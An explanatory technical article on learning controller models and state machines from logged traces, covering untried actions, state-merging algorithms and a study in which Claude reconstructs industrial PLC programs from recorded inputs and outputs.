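# Learning Safe Controller Models from Logged Data and Restricting Untried Actions

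## Why are actions missing from the log a problem?

Learning a controller from logged data means building control software from records of past operation, without trying anything new on the real equipment in the process. A controller is whatever chooses the next action, such as a thermostat, a program or an operator at a console. The plant is the system it acts on, such as a water tank, a vehicle or a data centre. A trace is a time-ordered record of what a controller observed and did, and a log is a collection of traces. Engineers use logs because trial and error on real equipment can be expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives robotics, health care and autonomous driving as examples.

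But the old controller tried only some of the available actions, and whoever builds the new one has to decide how to handle the actions it never tried.

### States, actions and policies

The state describes the plant at one moment, and an action is what the controller can do next. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy chemical process in which the state is a temperature and a concentration, and one of the actions is a high flow of coolant. From a medium temperature, that action has a 90% chance of bringing the process to a low temperature and a 10% chance of leaving it where it was because of a disturbance.

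A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The policy that produced the log is called the logging policy, behaviour policy or baseline policy. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The usual notation is π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) for the probability that the plant then moves to state s′.

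An engineer can learn three things from a log. The first is a model of the old controller, which describes how often it chose each action in each state. The second is a model of the plant, which describes what happened after each action in each state. Control engineers call learning this model system identification. The third is a new policy, preferably better than the old one. Learning a policy from a fixed log, with no new trials during training, is called offline reinforcement learning. Only some offline methods build a plant model first.

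An action's absence from the log can be evidence about the controller, but not about what the action would have done. For example, if a controller never filled a high tank in a hundred opportunities, that is decent evidence about how the controller behaves, but it doesn't show where the water would have gone.

### A tank with two gaps in its log

Take a tank whose level is low, normal or high, with a controller that can fill, hold or drain. The three levels are an abstraction, a mapping from raw signals (here a gauge reading) to a small set of symbols. The log contains 1,000 decisions:

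| Level | Fill | Hold | Drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 240 | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| Normal | 100 | 380 | 100 | 580 |
| High | 0 | 20 | 100 | 120 |

The unit of experience is the state-action pair, which is one action taken in one state. Coverage means how much of the state-action space the log contains and how often each pair occurs. This log contains seven of the nine possible pairs. The two missing pairs are draining a low tank and filling a high one. Fill is therefore an unseen action when the level is high, even though it occurs 340 times at other levels.

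The only accident in the log is an overflow that followed one of the 20 holds at high. So a pair can occur in the log and still be risky, and 20 trials are too few to estimate the risk precisely. With one accident in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

New sequences of actions are less of a problem than new state-action pairs. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) argues that a learner can't learn operations absent from a process plant's historical records, but can combine fragments of recorded operations into a better whole. For example, if a tank policy uses logged pairs in an order no operator ever used, the log still contains data on every step.

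### Two plants, one log

Now suppose there are two plants, each with a tank. Plant A has a cut-off valve that shuts the inlet whenever a fill command arrives while the level is high, so the command is harmless. Plant B has no such valve, and the same command floods the room. The plants are otherwise identical, including the small chance of an overflow during a hold.

The probability of any trace is a product, which Levine and colleagues write out for the general case. It starts with the probability of the first state and then multiplies in two factors per step:

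P(trace) = d₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The plants differ in a single factor, T(s′|high, fill). The log contains no fill at high, so that factor never enters the product, and the log has the same probability under both plants. No algorithm can therefore tell from the log which plant produced it. A log of a million decisions has the same defect if the logging policy never fills at high. Held-out traces, which engineers keep out of training and use only for testing, also have it because they come from the same controller.

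*Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) uses the corresponding condition for MDPs in general. Data can distinguish two MDPs only if they include a state-action pair on which the MDPs' rewards or transitions differ. In control theory, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) give a broader version in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*. They consider the set of all systems that could have produced the data. A property of the true system follows from the data only if every system in that set has it. For control, a single controller must meet the objective on every system in the set.

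That second requirement can sometimes be met without data on every action. A policy that always drains at high behaves identically in Plants A and B, so an engineer can judge it without knowing which plant is the real one. Finding the best policy is harder because the engineer would need to know whether filling at high is any good. Van Waarde and colleagues similarly find that, in the linear systems they study, designing a stabilising controller requires less of the data than designing an optimal one.

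The gap is dangerous in practice because ordinary software still produces estimates for actions missing from the log. A learned value function returns a number for fill at high, and the error in that number is called extrapolation error. Another common tool, inverse propensity scoring, reweights each logged reward by how much more or less often the new policy would have taken the logged action. Suppose each decision earns −1 if an overflow or a flood follows and 0 otherwise, and the old controller scores −0.001. A new policy copies the old controller at low and normal but always fills at high. None of the logged actions at high match the new policy, so they all get weight zero, and the policy's estimated score is 0, which is better than the old controller's. In Plant B, its true score for the same mix of levels is −0.12.

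*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that, for one-step decisions, the loss can be as large as the full range of rewards multiplied by the share of decisions in which a candidate policy takes actions the logging policy never takes. Even infinite data from the same logging policy would not shrink it. One alternative, which *DOLCE* (2025) discusses as partial identification, is to report a range instead of a score. For the policy that fills at high, the gap alone leaves a range from −0.12 to 0.

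### Why an action may be missing

An action may be missing from the log because the operators knew it was dangerous. If everyone on the shift knows that filling a tank when its level is already high floods the room, nobody does it, and the action's count in the log is zero. That zero is a valuable warning, but it looks the same as a zero that results from habit.

Statisticians who study medical treatments have the same problem. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) separates structural gaps, such as a protocol that forbids a treatment above a certain age, from random gaps, such as a small sample that happens to contain no diabetic men who received it. *Positivity* (2022) shows a table of patients that could have come from a population where a certain group can never have the missing treatment status, or from one where 1% of the group has it but the sample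 happened to include none of them. The tank's log is ambiguous in the same way. If operators filled at high once in every 100 opportunities, and the decisions were independent, 120 opportunities would still produce no fill about 30% of the time. *Positivity* adds that methods for structural gaps also work on random ones, but methods for random gaps may fail on structural ones, which is a reason to assume a gap is structural when in doubt.

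A deterministic controller also leaves gaps in the log because it always responds to the same reading with the same action. If the program drains at every high reading, the row for high becomes 0/0/120, and engineers can't tell from the log what draining changed and what a high tank would have done anyway. Feedback control often has this problem in a milder form. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) analyzes a system with two unknown parameters. Engineers can determine both when they drive the system with a known signal. Under feedback, the effects of the parameters are mixed with those of the controller's setting. To recover the parameters, engineers need to know that setting, and an outside input has to vary.

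Actions may also be missing from the log because the plant seldom visits a state, or because there are too many actions to try. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) deals with systems that have thousands or millions of actions, where the chance of having observed any particular one is very small.

The last reason is that the abstraction may hide an untried action even when the table has no zero in it. "High" might cover everything from 80% to 99% full, and the 20 holds might all have taken place below 85%. Holding at 98% would then be untried, even though the table shows 20 holds at "high". The operators may also have relied on something that nobody recorded, for instance by holding at high only when they could hear that the inlet pump was off. A new controller that holds at high regardless will then cause more than one overflow in 20 holds. *Why Online Reinforcement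 Learning is Causal* (2024) gives a player's health as an example of such an unobserved variable. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a plant transition when the old controller chose the action from its probability when someone imposes the action. The log gives only the first, so the method takes the worst case over all the transition models that fit the data.

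### Logs that contain only successes

Many logs are also biased toward success, because people keep the runs that worked. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, study a setting in which every trace is a successful execution and a failed trial is unacceptable. Such a log has only positive examples. In the tank, throwing out the run that ended in an overflow would leave 19 holds at high and no record that the tank can overflow.

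Positive examples never contradict a model that permits too much. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods that learn logical rules from traces, gives the extreme case of the rule "true", which every trace satisfies and which therefore fits any set of positive examples perfectly. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by searching for concise models that permit as little as possible beyond the examples. This preference is sensible, but it does not come from the data.

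E. Mark Gold published the classic result on this problem in 1967. Each trace can be treated as a string of symbols, and the set of all traces that a controller can produce as a language. Gold's learner receives strings one at a time, guesses the language after each, and succeeds if from some point on its guess is correct and never changes. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, no learner can do this from positive examples alone for the whole class of regular languages, which are the languages that finite state machines recognise. If a teacher also labels strings outside the language, learners can succeed even on the much larger class of context-sensitive languages.

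Johnson (2004) explains the proof clearly in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. To apply it to the tank, suppose controller 1 never holds more than once in a row at high, controller 2 never more than twice, and so on, while an unlimited controller may hold any number of times. We show the learner traces from controller 1 until it settles on controller 1, then traces from controller 2 until it settles on controller 2, and so on. If the learner always switches to each new controller, it changes its guess forever and never identifies the unlimited controller, which could also have produced all these traces. If at some stage it doesn't switch, it is wrong about the controller whose traces it is then receiving. Guessing "unlimited" early doesn't help, because if the true controller is controller 7, every later trace will still fit the wrong guess.

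The theorem applies only to classes of languages, and Johnson points out that no single language is unlearnable in Gold's sense. It does not cover finite classes, so a fixed limit on the number of states in the machine makes learning possible in principle, although the learner still cannot know when it has found the right machine. Methods that build a state machine by merging similar states also depend on added assumptions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), show that a learner can eventually produce new valid strings even where it cannot identify the language, so adding some valid sequences to a log is easier than finding exactly which sequences are valid.

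Gold assumed that every string of the language eventually appears. A plant's log is worse in this respect, because a logging policy that avoids filling at high guarantees that some of the plant's possible traces never appear in it.

### Permitting too little or too much

A learned model is sound if everything it permits works in the real system, and complete if it permits everything that works. Fitting the log doesn't guarantee either property. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) gives the example of a model with correct effects for every action but no conditions on when an action is possible. This model agrees with every recorded run, but plans made with it may fail.

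Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, treat the two properties as the ends of a range. A sound model is at the pessimistic end and permits only what the examples prove possible. A complete model is at the optimistic end and rules out only what recorded failures disprove. The sound model permits more as successes are added, and the complete model permits less as failures are added, until the two meet. Their guarantees assume that an action always has the same effect in the same state. That assumption doesn't hold for the tank, so whether a sound model should permit holding at high depends on whether one overflow in 20 counts as working.

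A sound model can rule out safe actions because they are missing from the log. For example, a crew that wants to empty the tank for cleaning has to drain it at low. The log never shows this, so a model limited to the seven logged pairs has no plan for the job, even if draining at low is safe. Stern and Juba accept such failures so that any plan the model does produce is certain to work.

Responses to a missing action strike this balance differently. The simplest is to forbid the action. A shield removes actions judged too risky before the policy chooses, and a fallback action or controller takes over when no acceptable action remains. Sachdeva and colleagues note that if the best action in some situation is missing from the log, forbidding it means the new policy can never choose it, however much experience there is with similar actions in similar situations. Whether forbidding should be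 the default depends largely on how much harm trying a wrong action would do.

A softer response is to lower the estimated value of state-action pairs that seldom occur in the log, which *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a natural approach. This is a form of pessimism, which means treating uncertain outcomes as bad when choosing actions. The policy can still choose a rarely logged action if its apparent benefit outweighs the penalty. A third option is copying, which keeps the new policy close to the old controller's choices, including its poor ones. Sachdeva and colleagues got particularly good results in their own experiments from a related restriction, which allows only policies that rarely take unsupported actions.

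The remaining response is to gather more data, and a small gap may take few new samples to fill. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with three states and three actions in which the log covers seven of the nine pairs well and the other two not at all. The learner needs new samples of only those two, and the number needed grows roughly as one over the error it can tolerate. The tank's log also lacks two pairs, draining at low and filling at high. Draining a low tank once, with somebody watching, may waste some water and take a little time, while a trial fill at high could flood the room.

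## How is a state machine built from recorded traces?

Whether an action counts as untried depends on which situations the model groups together. The table of the tank's log groups all high readings together, so the third hold in a row counts as "hold at high", a pair that occurs 20 times. A state machine can distinguish the third hold from the first because its current state depends on what happened before. It has a finite number of states, joined by arrows labeled with symbols such as "hold". Each state represents a group of histories, and its outgoing arrows show what may happen next.

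Passive learning builds a state machine from a fixed set of traces, whereas active learning lets the algorithm run new experiments on the system. An old log allows only passive learning, which usually takes four steps. Engineers first turn the raw signals into symbols. An algorithm then arranges the traces in a tree, merges states that the data doesn't distinguish, and converts counts into probabilities.

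### A merge worked by hand

Suppose the tank starts at normal, one fill raises it to high, and one drain brings it back. The symbols are just the three actions, and the log contains 100 traces of three kinds:

- fill, drain (84 traces)
- fill, hold, drain (12 traces)
- fill, hold, hold, drain (4 traces)

These numbers match the earlier table, which had 100 fills at normal, and 20 holds and 100 drains at high.

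The algorithm starts with a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct beginning of a recorded trace. This tree has seven states: the start, an end state for each kind of trace, and three states in which the tank is high.

| State | History | Visits | Followed by hold | Followed by drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | fill | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| H1 | fill, hold | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| H2 | fill, hold, hold | 4 | 0 | 4 |

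The tree permits only the recorded traces. After two holds, the only possible next step is to drain. Habermehl and Loulergue (2026) note in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* that a machine like this fits the data but doesn't generalise, and that the algorithm goes beyond the recorded traces by merging states.

We can now merge H0 and H1 because either a hold or a drain can follow each of them. The merged state must have a single destination for each action. Draining led from H0 and H1 to different end states, so those end states must merge too. Holding led from H0 to H1 and from H1 to H2, so H2 must join the merged state, and its end state must merge with the other end states. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, call these additional merges implied merges. Three states remain, which we can call start, high and end. A hold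 now leads from high back to high.

The merged machine accepts "fill, hold, hold, hold, drain", which nobody recorded. It also accepts a hundred holds in a row. One of the 20 holds in the log led to an overflow, and if every hold had an independent 5% chance of causing one, ten holds in a row would overflow the tank about 40% of the time.

### When may two states merge?

Biermann and Feldman published the k-tails rule in 1972. In a common version for logs, the rule merges two states if the same sequences of up to k steps follow both. With k = 1, H0 and H1 merge, because a hold or a drain can follow either. With k = 2, they stay separate, because two more holds can follow H0 but not H1. The resulting machine therefore permits any number of holds with k = 1, but at most two with k = 2. The log doesn't determine k, so the engineer has to choose it.

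RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference) merges two states unless the result would accept a trace labelled as forbidden. With no forbidden traces, it allows every merge, and the whole tree collapses into one state that permits every action in any order. In the tank example, this machine permits two fills in a row, the second when the tank is already at high. Majumdar, Mukherjee and Raskin (2025) give the same reason for needing negative examples in *Learning Event-recording Automata Passively*.

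If the engineer then forbids "fill, fill" and counts every beginning of a recorded trace as allowed, RPNI keeps H0 separate from the start. It merges the first end state with the start, which is sensible because a drained tank can be filled again. But it also merges H1 with the start, because it tries the earliest state first and no forbidden trace rules this out. The machine now accepts "fill, hold, fill", which again fills a tank that is already high. RPNI merges H1 with H0 only when the engineer forbids that sequence too.

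EDSM (evidence-driven state merging) instead starts with the merge that has the most evidence in its favour. It comes from a competition in learning automata. *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) reports that Price's winning algorithm ordered merges this way. One simple score is the number of states that a merge absorbs into others. Once H0 is separate from the start state, merging H0 with H1 scores 4, because H1, H2 and two end states disappear. Every other available merge scores 1. EDSM therefore merges H0 and H1 first, and the resulting machine does not accept "fill, hold, fill", even if the engineer has forbidden only "fill, fill", but it still permits the third hold.

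If the traces record inputs and outputs and the system is deterministic, forbidden traces don't have to come from accidents. Two states that give different outputs for the same input can't be merged, so the conflict serves as a negative example. But the tank's controller isn't deterministic in this sense. After the same fill and the same high reading, it held 16 times and drained 84 times, which RPNI can't represent.

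Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina introduced in *Learning Stochastic Regular Grammars by Means of a State Merging Method* (1994), compares frequencies instead and needs no negative examples. Suppose the traces reach one state n₁ times and a certain symbol follows f₁ times, and the corresponding counts for another state are n₂ and f₂. The states pass the test, which uses Hoeffding's bound on sampling error, if

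|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

Alergia applies this test to every symbol and to the share of traces that end in the state. It then repeats the test on the states that follow. The engineer chooses α, and a smaller α leads to more merging.

With α = 0.05, the square root at the front is about 1.36. A hold follows H0 16% of the time and H1 25% of the time. The difference of 0.09 is far below the limit of 0.48, so this part of the test passes. For H1 and H2 the limit is 1.02. Two proportions can't differ by more than 1, so the test would have passed whatever the four traces through H2 had shown. All three states therefore merge. The test would keep them apart only if the log were about 30 times as long, with the same proportions.

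This default is the opposite of pessimism, because when data are scarce, Alergia finds no significant difference between two states and merges them. A rare situation then gets the same permissions as a common one.

The last step calculates each action's probability by dividing its count by the number of visits to the state. The merged high state has 120 visits, 20 of them followed by a hold, so the machine gives a hold a probability of 1/6 at every visit. In the log, two holds were followed by a drain all four times, but the machine still gives a third hold a probability of 1/6.

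These probabilities can also be used to detect anomalies. *FlexFringe* (2022), a state-merging tool, does this with the logs of a distributed file system, and its detector outperformed an existing one based on neural networks. An over-merged machine is worse at this because it assigns sizeable probabilities to some sequences that never occurred.

### The same log with different gaps

| Method | Forbidden traces | Permits a third hold? | Permits a fill at high? |
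|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree alone | none | no | no |
| k-tails, k = 2 | none | no | no |
| k-tails, k = 1 | none | yes | no |
| Alergia, α = 0.05 | none | yes | no |
| EDSM | fill, fill | yes | no |
| RPNI | fill, fill | yes | yes, after a hold |
| RPNI | none | yes | yes |

All seven machines accept every trace in the log, but they differ in which unlogged traces they accept. An engineer who says that a new controller "only does what the log shows" therefore has to specify the symbols and merge rule. A shield built on one of these machines also allows any traces that merging added.

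The choice of symbols can prevent some of the damage. If each symbol included the level, as in "fill at normal", merging could add new orders of the recorded state-action pairs but no new pairs. If the log had no fill at high, the model would have none either. New orders are usually the smaller risk, but only if the level captures everything that matters. If a leaking inlet slowly raises the water during each hold, the third hold is more dangerous than the first, although both are recorded as "hold at high".

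### A general framework in AALpy

State-merging algorithms with different merge rules share most of their steps. Von Berg and Aichernig used this overlap in 2025 to add a general state-merging framework to AALpy, an open-source Python library that had mainly offered active learning. Their framework stores every kind of machine in the same form, as states and transitions with inputs, outputs and a count of how often each transition occurred. The user specifies whether the machine is deterministic, nondeterministic or probabilistic, and can supply one function that decides whether two states are compatible and another that scores a proposed merge. RPNI needs neither function, and EDSM can be written in a few lines of code.

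The search uses coloured states. Red states are settled, and at first only the start state is red. Blue states are unsettled states one step away from a red state. In each round, a blue state that is incompatible with every red state becomes red. If there is no such state, the algorithm carries out the best-scoring merge of a blue state with a red one. It stops when all states are red. With this method, von Berg and Aichernig learned machines with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

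They also show what happens when data are scarce. Their example is a car alarm that goes off when someone opens a locked car. In a faulty version, the system fails 10% of the time to notice that a door has closed. They generated 200 random traces of 10 to 20 steps and tried several merge rules. A version of Alergia for systems with inputs and outputs merged too many states, a known problem with small samples, and produced a machine that was off by one state. When they added evidence scores and checked each merged group as a whole, one mistake remained. The method merged the faulty armed state with the working one, so the model contained less information about how to reproduce the fault, which a model meant for safety should keep.

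The framework also lets engineers use their knowledge of the system to decide which states must not be merged. In the car, an odd number of lock commands so far means a different physical condition from an even number, and the same is true for the door. Von Berg and Aichernig refused to merge states that differed in either respect. This gave the same machine as the evidence scores, including the one mistake. The tank's engineers could refuse to merge states with different numbers of consecutive holds. A rule like this is easier to write than a complete list of forbidden traces, but writing it still requires knowing that repeated holds matter.

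### Choosing intervals for numeric signals

Real controllers read numbers, so someone has to divide each signal's range into intervals before a tree can be built. In August 2026, Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues presented MELA, a method that chooses the intervals based on how the system behaves, in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning*. They tested it on a simulated aircraft autopilot and a network router's intrusion detector, which moves between five states from "Safe" to "Alert" as traffic changes.

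For each numeric input, MELA trains a decision tree to predict the system's state from that input alone. It then uses the tree's thresholds as boundaries, keeping only those that lead to a group containing at least 20% of the readings, with at least 70% of that group sharing one system state. For the number of network flows, this gave boundaries at 454 and 3,500.

Intervals can still be too coarse. If an input of 47 leads to one state and an input of 52 leads to another after the same history, an interval from 40 to 60 makes the two traces contradict each other. MELA then grows a deeper tree to split the interval. When the tree reaches its maximum depth, MELA deletes the traces that still conflict. Ayoughi and colleagues deleted only 0.1% of their traces, but anyone using the method for safety should look at the deleted traces, since they may show unusual behaviour rather than noise.

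To measure the effect of the boundaries, they compared MELA with a version that used the same inputs and number of intervals but made the intervals equally wide. Both versions then used AALpy's state merging. Across 15 comparisons, MELA's machines had 49.20% fewer states and transitions on average, and their accuracy on new traces was 41.71% higher. The accuracy difference was statistically significant in nine of the 15. In one case, MELA produced a machine with 3 states, while the version with equal intervals produced one with 290 from the same traces. Poor boundaries put readings that lead to different states under one symbol, and the learner presumably has to add states to account for the difference.

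This is good evidence that boundaries matter, but weaker evidence that MELA's are better than an expert's, because experts chose only the inputs for the alternative that Ayoughi and colleagues call "expertise-based". Faghihi (2026), in the thesis *Statistical Machine Learning for Automata-Based Modelling of Simulink Autopilot System*, compared MELA with manually chosen inputs and intervals on an autopilot and found smaller gains, with 11.6% fewer states and transitions and 18.5% better accuracy. The traces in the MELA study came from a testbed and a simulator, and the method generates more of them when accuracy is too low, which an engineer with only an old log can't do. The accuracy test penalises a machine for rejecting a real trace or predicting the wrong state, but doesn't penalise it for having a transition that no real trace uses.

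If the tank's holds at high all happened below 85% full, a decision tree trained on the controller's actions could find that boundary, and holding at 98% would correctly count as unseen. But high readings make up only 12% of the tank's decisions, so a boundary inside that range would usually fail the 20% requirement. Even with better thresholds, if the old controller drains at every level above 85%, its actions provide no basis for the tree to separate 86% from 98%, though the plant may be much closer to overflowing at 98%.

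MELA keeps the prefix tree as a record of what happened. When the merged machine violates a requirement, MELA checks whether the tree violates it too. If it doesn't, MELA attributes the violation to merging and reports the requirement as satisfied. That is reasonable for checking what the old system did during the recorded runs. But for someone who wants to run a new controller on the merged machine, "satisfied" would mean only that no recorded trace broke the requirement.

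Another approach is to learn the intervals and the states together. Habermehl and Loulergue's algorithm SAI (June 2026) starts with transitions that accept every number, and splits a range only when positive and negative examples conflict. They point out that if 0 is a positive example and 100 a negative one, the boundary could lie anywhere between them. In their worked run, SAI splits at 100, so it treats everything from 0 to 99 like the positive example. This would be risky for the tank. If a fill at 60% full worked and one at 95% caused an overflow, the same rule would permit a fill at 94%. SAI provably finds the right machine if the examples are rich enough, but this requires examples exactly at the boundaries. For the tank, these would include a failed fill at the lowest level at which filling fails.

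### Adding elapsed time

A plain automaton represents the order of events but not the time between them. Draining two minutes after a fill gives the same trace, "fill, drain", as draining two hours after it. One remedy is to record a symbol at fixed intervals, so that the number of repeated symbols represents duration. Ayoughi and colleagues, for example, sampled their intrusion detector every ten seconds. But merging tends to turn repeated symbols into a loop, as it did with the holds, and the machine then no longer tracks how many repeats occurred.

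Timed automata add clocks, and a transition can require a clock to be within a range. In an event-recording automaton, each kind of event has its own clock, which resets whenever that event occurs and so shows the time since it last occurred. A machine for the tank could allow a drain only if the last fill was less than five minutes ago, whatever happened in between. Majumdar and colleagues consider such machines easier to interpret than general timed automata, in which any transition may reset any clock.

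The LEAP algorithm learns event-recording automata by merging states, and allows a merge only if the resulting automaton accepts none of the negative examples. An example can cover a range of times, such as "a second press within one time unit". Checking a merge against such examples is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so LEAP uses a constraint solver for the check.

In one case, an engineer wanted an alarm to sound immediately whenever someone pressed a button twice within one time unit. From four positive and three negative examples, LEAP produced a machine that also allowed no alarm to sound when a third press came right after a late second press. The engineer could see this unwanted sequence in the machine and added it as a negative example, after which LEAP found the correct machine. This worked because someone who knew the requirement inspected the behavior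 that the merges had added.

Majumdar and colleagues designed LEAP for engineers who write examples by hand. They explain how to apply it to logs by replacing each exact time with a narrow standard range, but they didn't test it on any logs. When they split their handwritten examples into such narrow ranges, the button problem took 87 seconds instead of 0.1, and seven of the ten test problems reached the 15-minute limit. A real log might be easier to handle because it would contain only the combinations that occurred, but LEAP would still need negative examples from another source.

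Some methods learn timed machines from positive traces alone, including TAG, which *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) lists among recent approaches. TAG learns real-time automata, which can limit only the time between one event and the next. For the tank, such a machine could require each hold or drain to follow the previous action within a minute, but it could not limit the total time since the fill if any number of holds is allowed. LEAP could learn a limit on that total time, but only if somebody supplied an example of a drain that came too late.

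## How accurate are recovered controllers beyond the recording?

All the machines built from the tank's log accept every recorded trace, so replaying the log can't show which of them correctly predicts behavior outside it. Testing that requires inputs the learner never saw, and either the original controller or more data from it. Chang and Khan (2026) ran such a test in *Trace2ST* on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that control facilities such as substations and water-treatment plants.

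In each short cycle, or scan, a PLC reads its inputs, runs its program once and sets its outputs. Timers and counters keep their values between scans, so the same inputs can lead to different outputs. Many plants have lost the source code of decades-old programs but still have the inputs and outputs in their archives. Chang and Khan asked whether a large language model could write a working replacement from those records alone.

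### Writing programs from traces

They used 47 programs that other people had written, ranging from a traffic light to interlocks, which block an action until its safety conditions hold. Each recording covered 4,000 scans of 100 milliseconds, or just under seven minutes. That is too much text for a prompt, so a compressor summarized it as the variables, a sample of output changes, the raw rows around rare events, and possible rules. For example, a constant delay between an input change and an output change suggests a timer. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then wrote a program in Structured Text, a standard language for PLCs.

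Chang and Khan tested each candidate program by replaying the recorded inputs scan by scan and measuring scan agreement, the share of scans on which every output matched the record. Claude received excerpts around the mismatches and could revise the program, with at most three checks in total. Chang and Khan removed the original source code from the machine before each run, so Claude never saw it.

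The scores also depend on the software that runs the programs. Chang and Khan wrote their own software and compared it with an independent compiler on 144 pairs of programs and traces. The two agreed on every scan in 135 pairs. The remaining nine differed only because one tool converted times to seconds and the other to milliseconds.

### Agreement on new inputs

Two further kinds of trace tested the programs on new inputs. A held-out trace used the same kind of random inputs as the recording, in a different sequence. A probe trace used inputs designed to trigger behavior that random inputs rarely reach, such as a reset after a fault or a counter reaching its limit. For comparison, EDSM, the state-merging algorithm from the previous section, learned an automaton from the same recordings.

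| Trace | Claude's programs | EDSM automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| Held-out (45 programs) | 0.941 | 0.397 |
| Probe | 0.832 | 0.336 |

Claude's programs matched the recording exactly in 43 of 47 cases, but matched the probe trace exactly in only 12. The score for one program, a pulse generator, fell from 1.00 on the recording to 0.13 on the probe trace. The held-out traces did not reveal many of these errors because they came from the same kind of random inputs and tended to leave out the same branches. In 21 of the 47 programs, random inputs left at least one output unchanged, and a candidate that never changes that output gets a perfect score for it.

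The errors were mostly in branches that never ran during the recording. In an earlier trial with three synthetic controllers, one recording showed only a minimum length for a timer. Claude's program used 1 second, but the true value was 1.5 seconds. Agreement on the held-out trace was 0.70.

To test whether missing evidence caused the errors, Chang and Khan took 31 programs whose candidates had made errors on the probes, and gave new Claude agents the recording plus one probe trace. On a second probe trace that neither the old nor the new candidates had seen, mean agreement rose from 0.803 to 0.984, and the number of programs with perfect agreement rose from 1 to 20. This is strong evidence that the recordings had limited accuracy. But both probe traces had the same design and differed only in their random sequence, so 0.984 is weak evidence of accuracy on branches that this design doesn't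 reach.

The improvement also appeared in a check that doesn't use recorded outputs. Thirty of the programs come with 275 written rules of the form "whenever this holds, that must hold", and 201 of the rules concern safety. The original programs satisfy 273 of the rules. The programs Claude wrote satisfied 250 when Claude had only the recording, and 271 after the extra probe.

Probing requires an old controller that still runs. An engineer can disconnect it from the plant and feed it artificial inputs without risking equipment. This shows what the controller does after a fault but not how the plant responds, so the engineer still won't know from probing whether filling a high tank is safe.

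### Guesses for unseen inputs

The automaton's low scores partly reflect how it handled missing data. When a state and an input had never occurred together in the recording, it returned the most common output for that input. This guess could be dangerous. If a controller usually opens the inlet when the level is low, and the recording contains no low level after an emergency stop, the automaton would open the inlet in that case too. A cautious version would give no answer and leave the decision to a fallback, but that would also count as an error under scan agreement. The score of 0.397 is therefore a poor guide to how safe an automaton would be if it were restricted to recorded pairs.

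The automaton also had no timers, which Chang and Khan acknowledge weakens the comparison. It had to count scans with states instead, so at 100 milliseconds per scan, a three-second delay takes 30 states. One program's automaton had 5,512 states. Even with a probe trace in its training data, the automaton scored only 0.439 on new probes. One of the passive learners for timed automata that Majumdar and colleagues list would have made a fairer comparison. Chang and Khan conclude that recovering a program's structure is hard, not that automata learning is ineffective.

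When an input reaches a branch that the recording never exercised, the output of Claude's program is also a guess, and nothing marks it as one. These guesses are better, presumably because Claude's training data contained many examples of how engineers write timers and interlocks. It might even have contained these particular programs, which are public. To test for this, Chang and Khan replaced ten programs with published variants, each with one deliberate change in behavior, and kept the original names. Claude's new versions agreed with the changed programs on 98% of held-out scans and with the originals on only 41%, so Claude was evidently working from the traces.

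When several agents reconstructed the same program, their agreement on the probes differed by at most 0.09, and only where the recording left a branch undetermined. An engineer could use such differences to find untested branches, but agents based on the same model may well make the same wrong guess. In their notes, the agents consistently attributed unexplained scans to behavior missing from the trace, such as a counter that never reached its limit. An engineer could also use these notes to choose which branches to probe or block.

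All the agents used one family of language models, and most results come from single runs. The 30 programs with written rules share a basic structure and amount to perhaps five to eight distinct types. The recordings were unusually complete because they included every scan. Plant archives typically store one sample per second, which would be one scan in ten.

### A water-treatment testbed

Chang and Khan used real measurements from HAI, a public dataset from a testbed in which real controllers run a simulated plant. In its water-treatment process, a Siemens PLC drives a valve and a pump. Given 24 hours of data, Claude found the same structure for the pump that the researchers had worked out by hand. The pump stops when the load on a simulated power plant exceeds about 352 megawatts or the tank gets too full, and restarts only below a lower threshold.

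On 64 hours of unseen data, the program's commands matched the recorded ones with an R² of 0.997 for the valve and 0.995 for the pump, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of this data came from ordinary operation, so these scores can be compared with scores on held-out traces but not with scores on probes.

The test data included one staged attack on this process, which manipulated the pump command for 96 seconds. Chang and Khan set an alarm to go off when the recorded command differed from the program's by more than a fixed amount for ten seconds. This alarm detected the attack and raised 12 false alarms, while an alarm based on a fixed normal range raised 489. All 12 occurred when the load was within one megawatt of a switching threshold, where the real controller may have used a signal that the dataset lacks. One attack is too few to estimate a detection rate, and the deviation was larger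 in seven other one-minute windows than during the attack.

### State machines from the logs of AI agents

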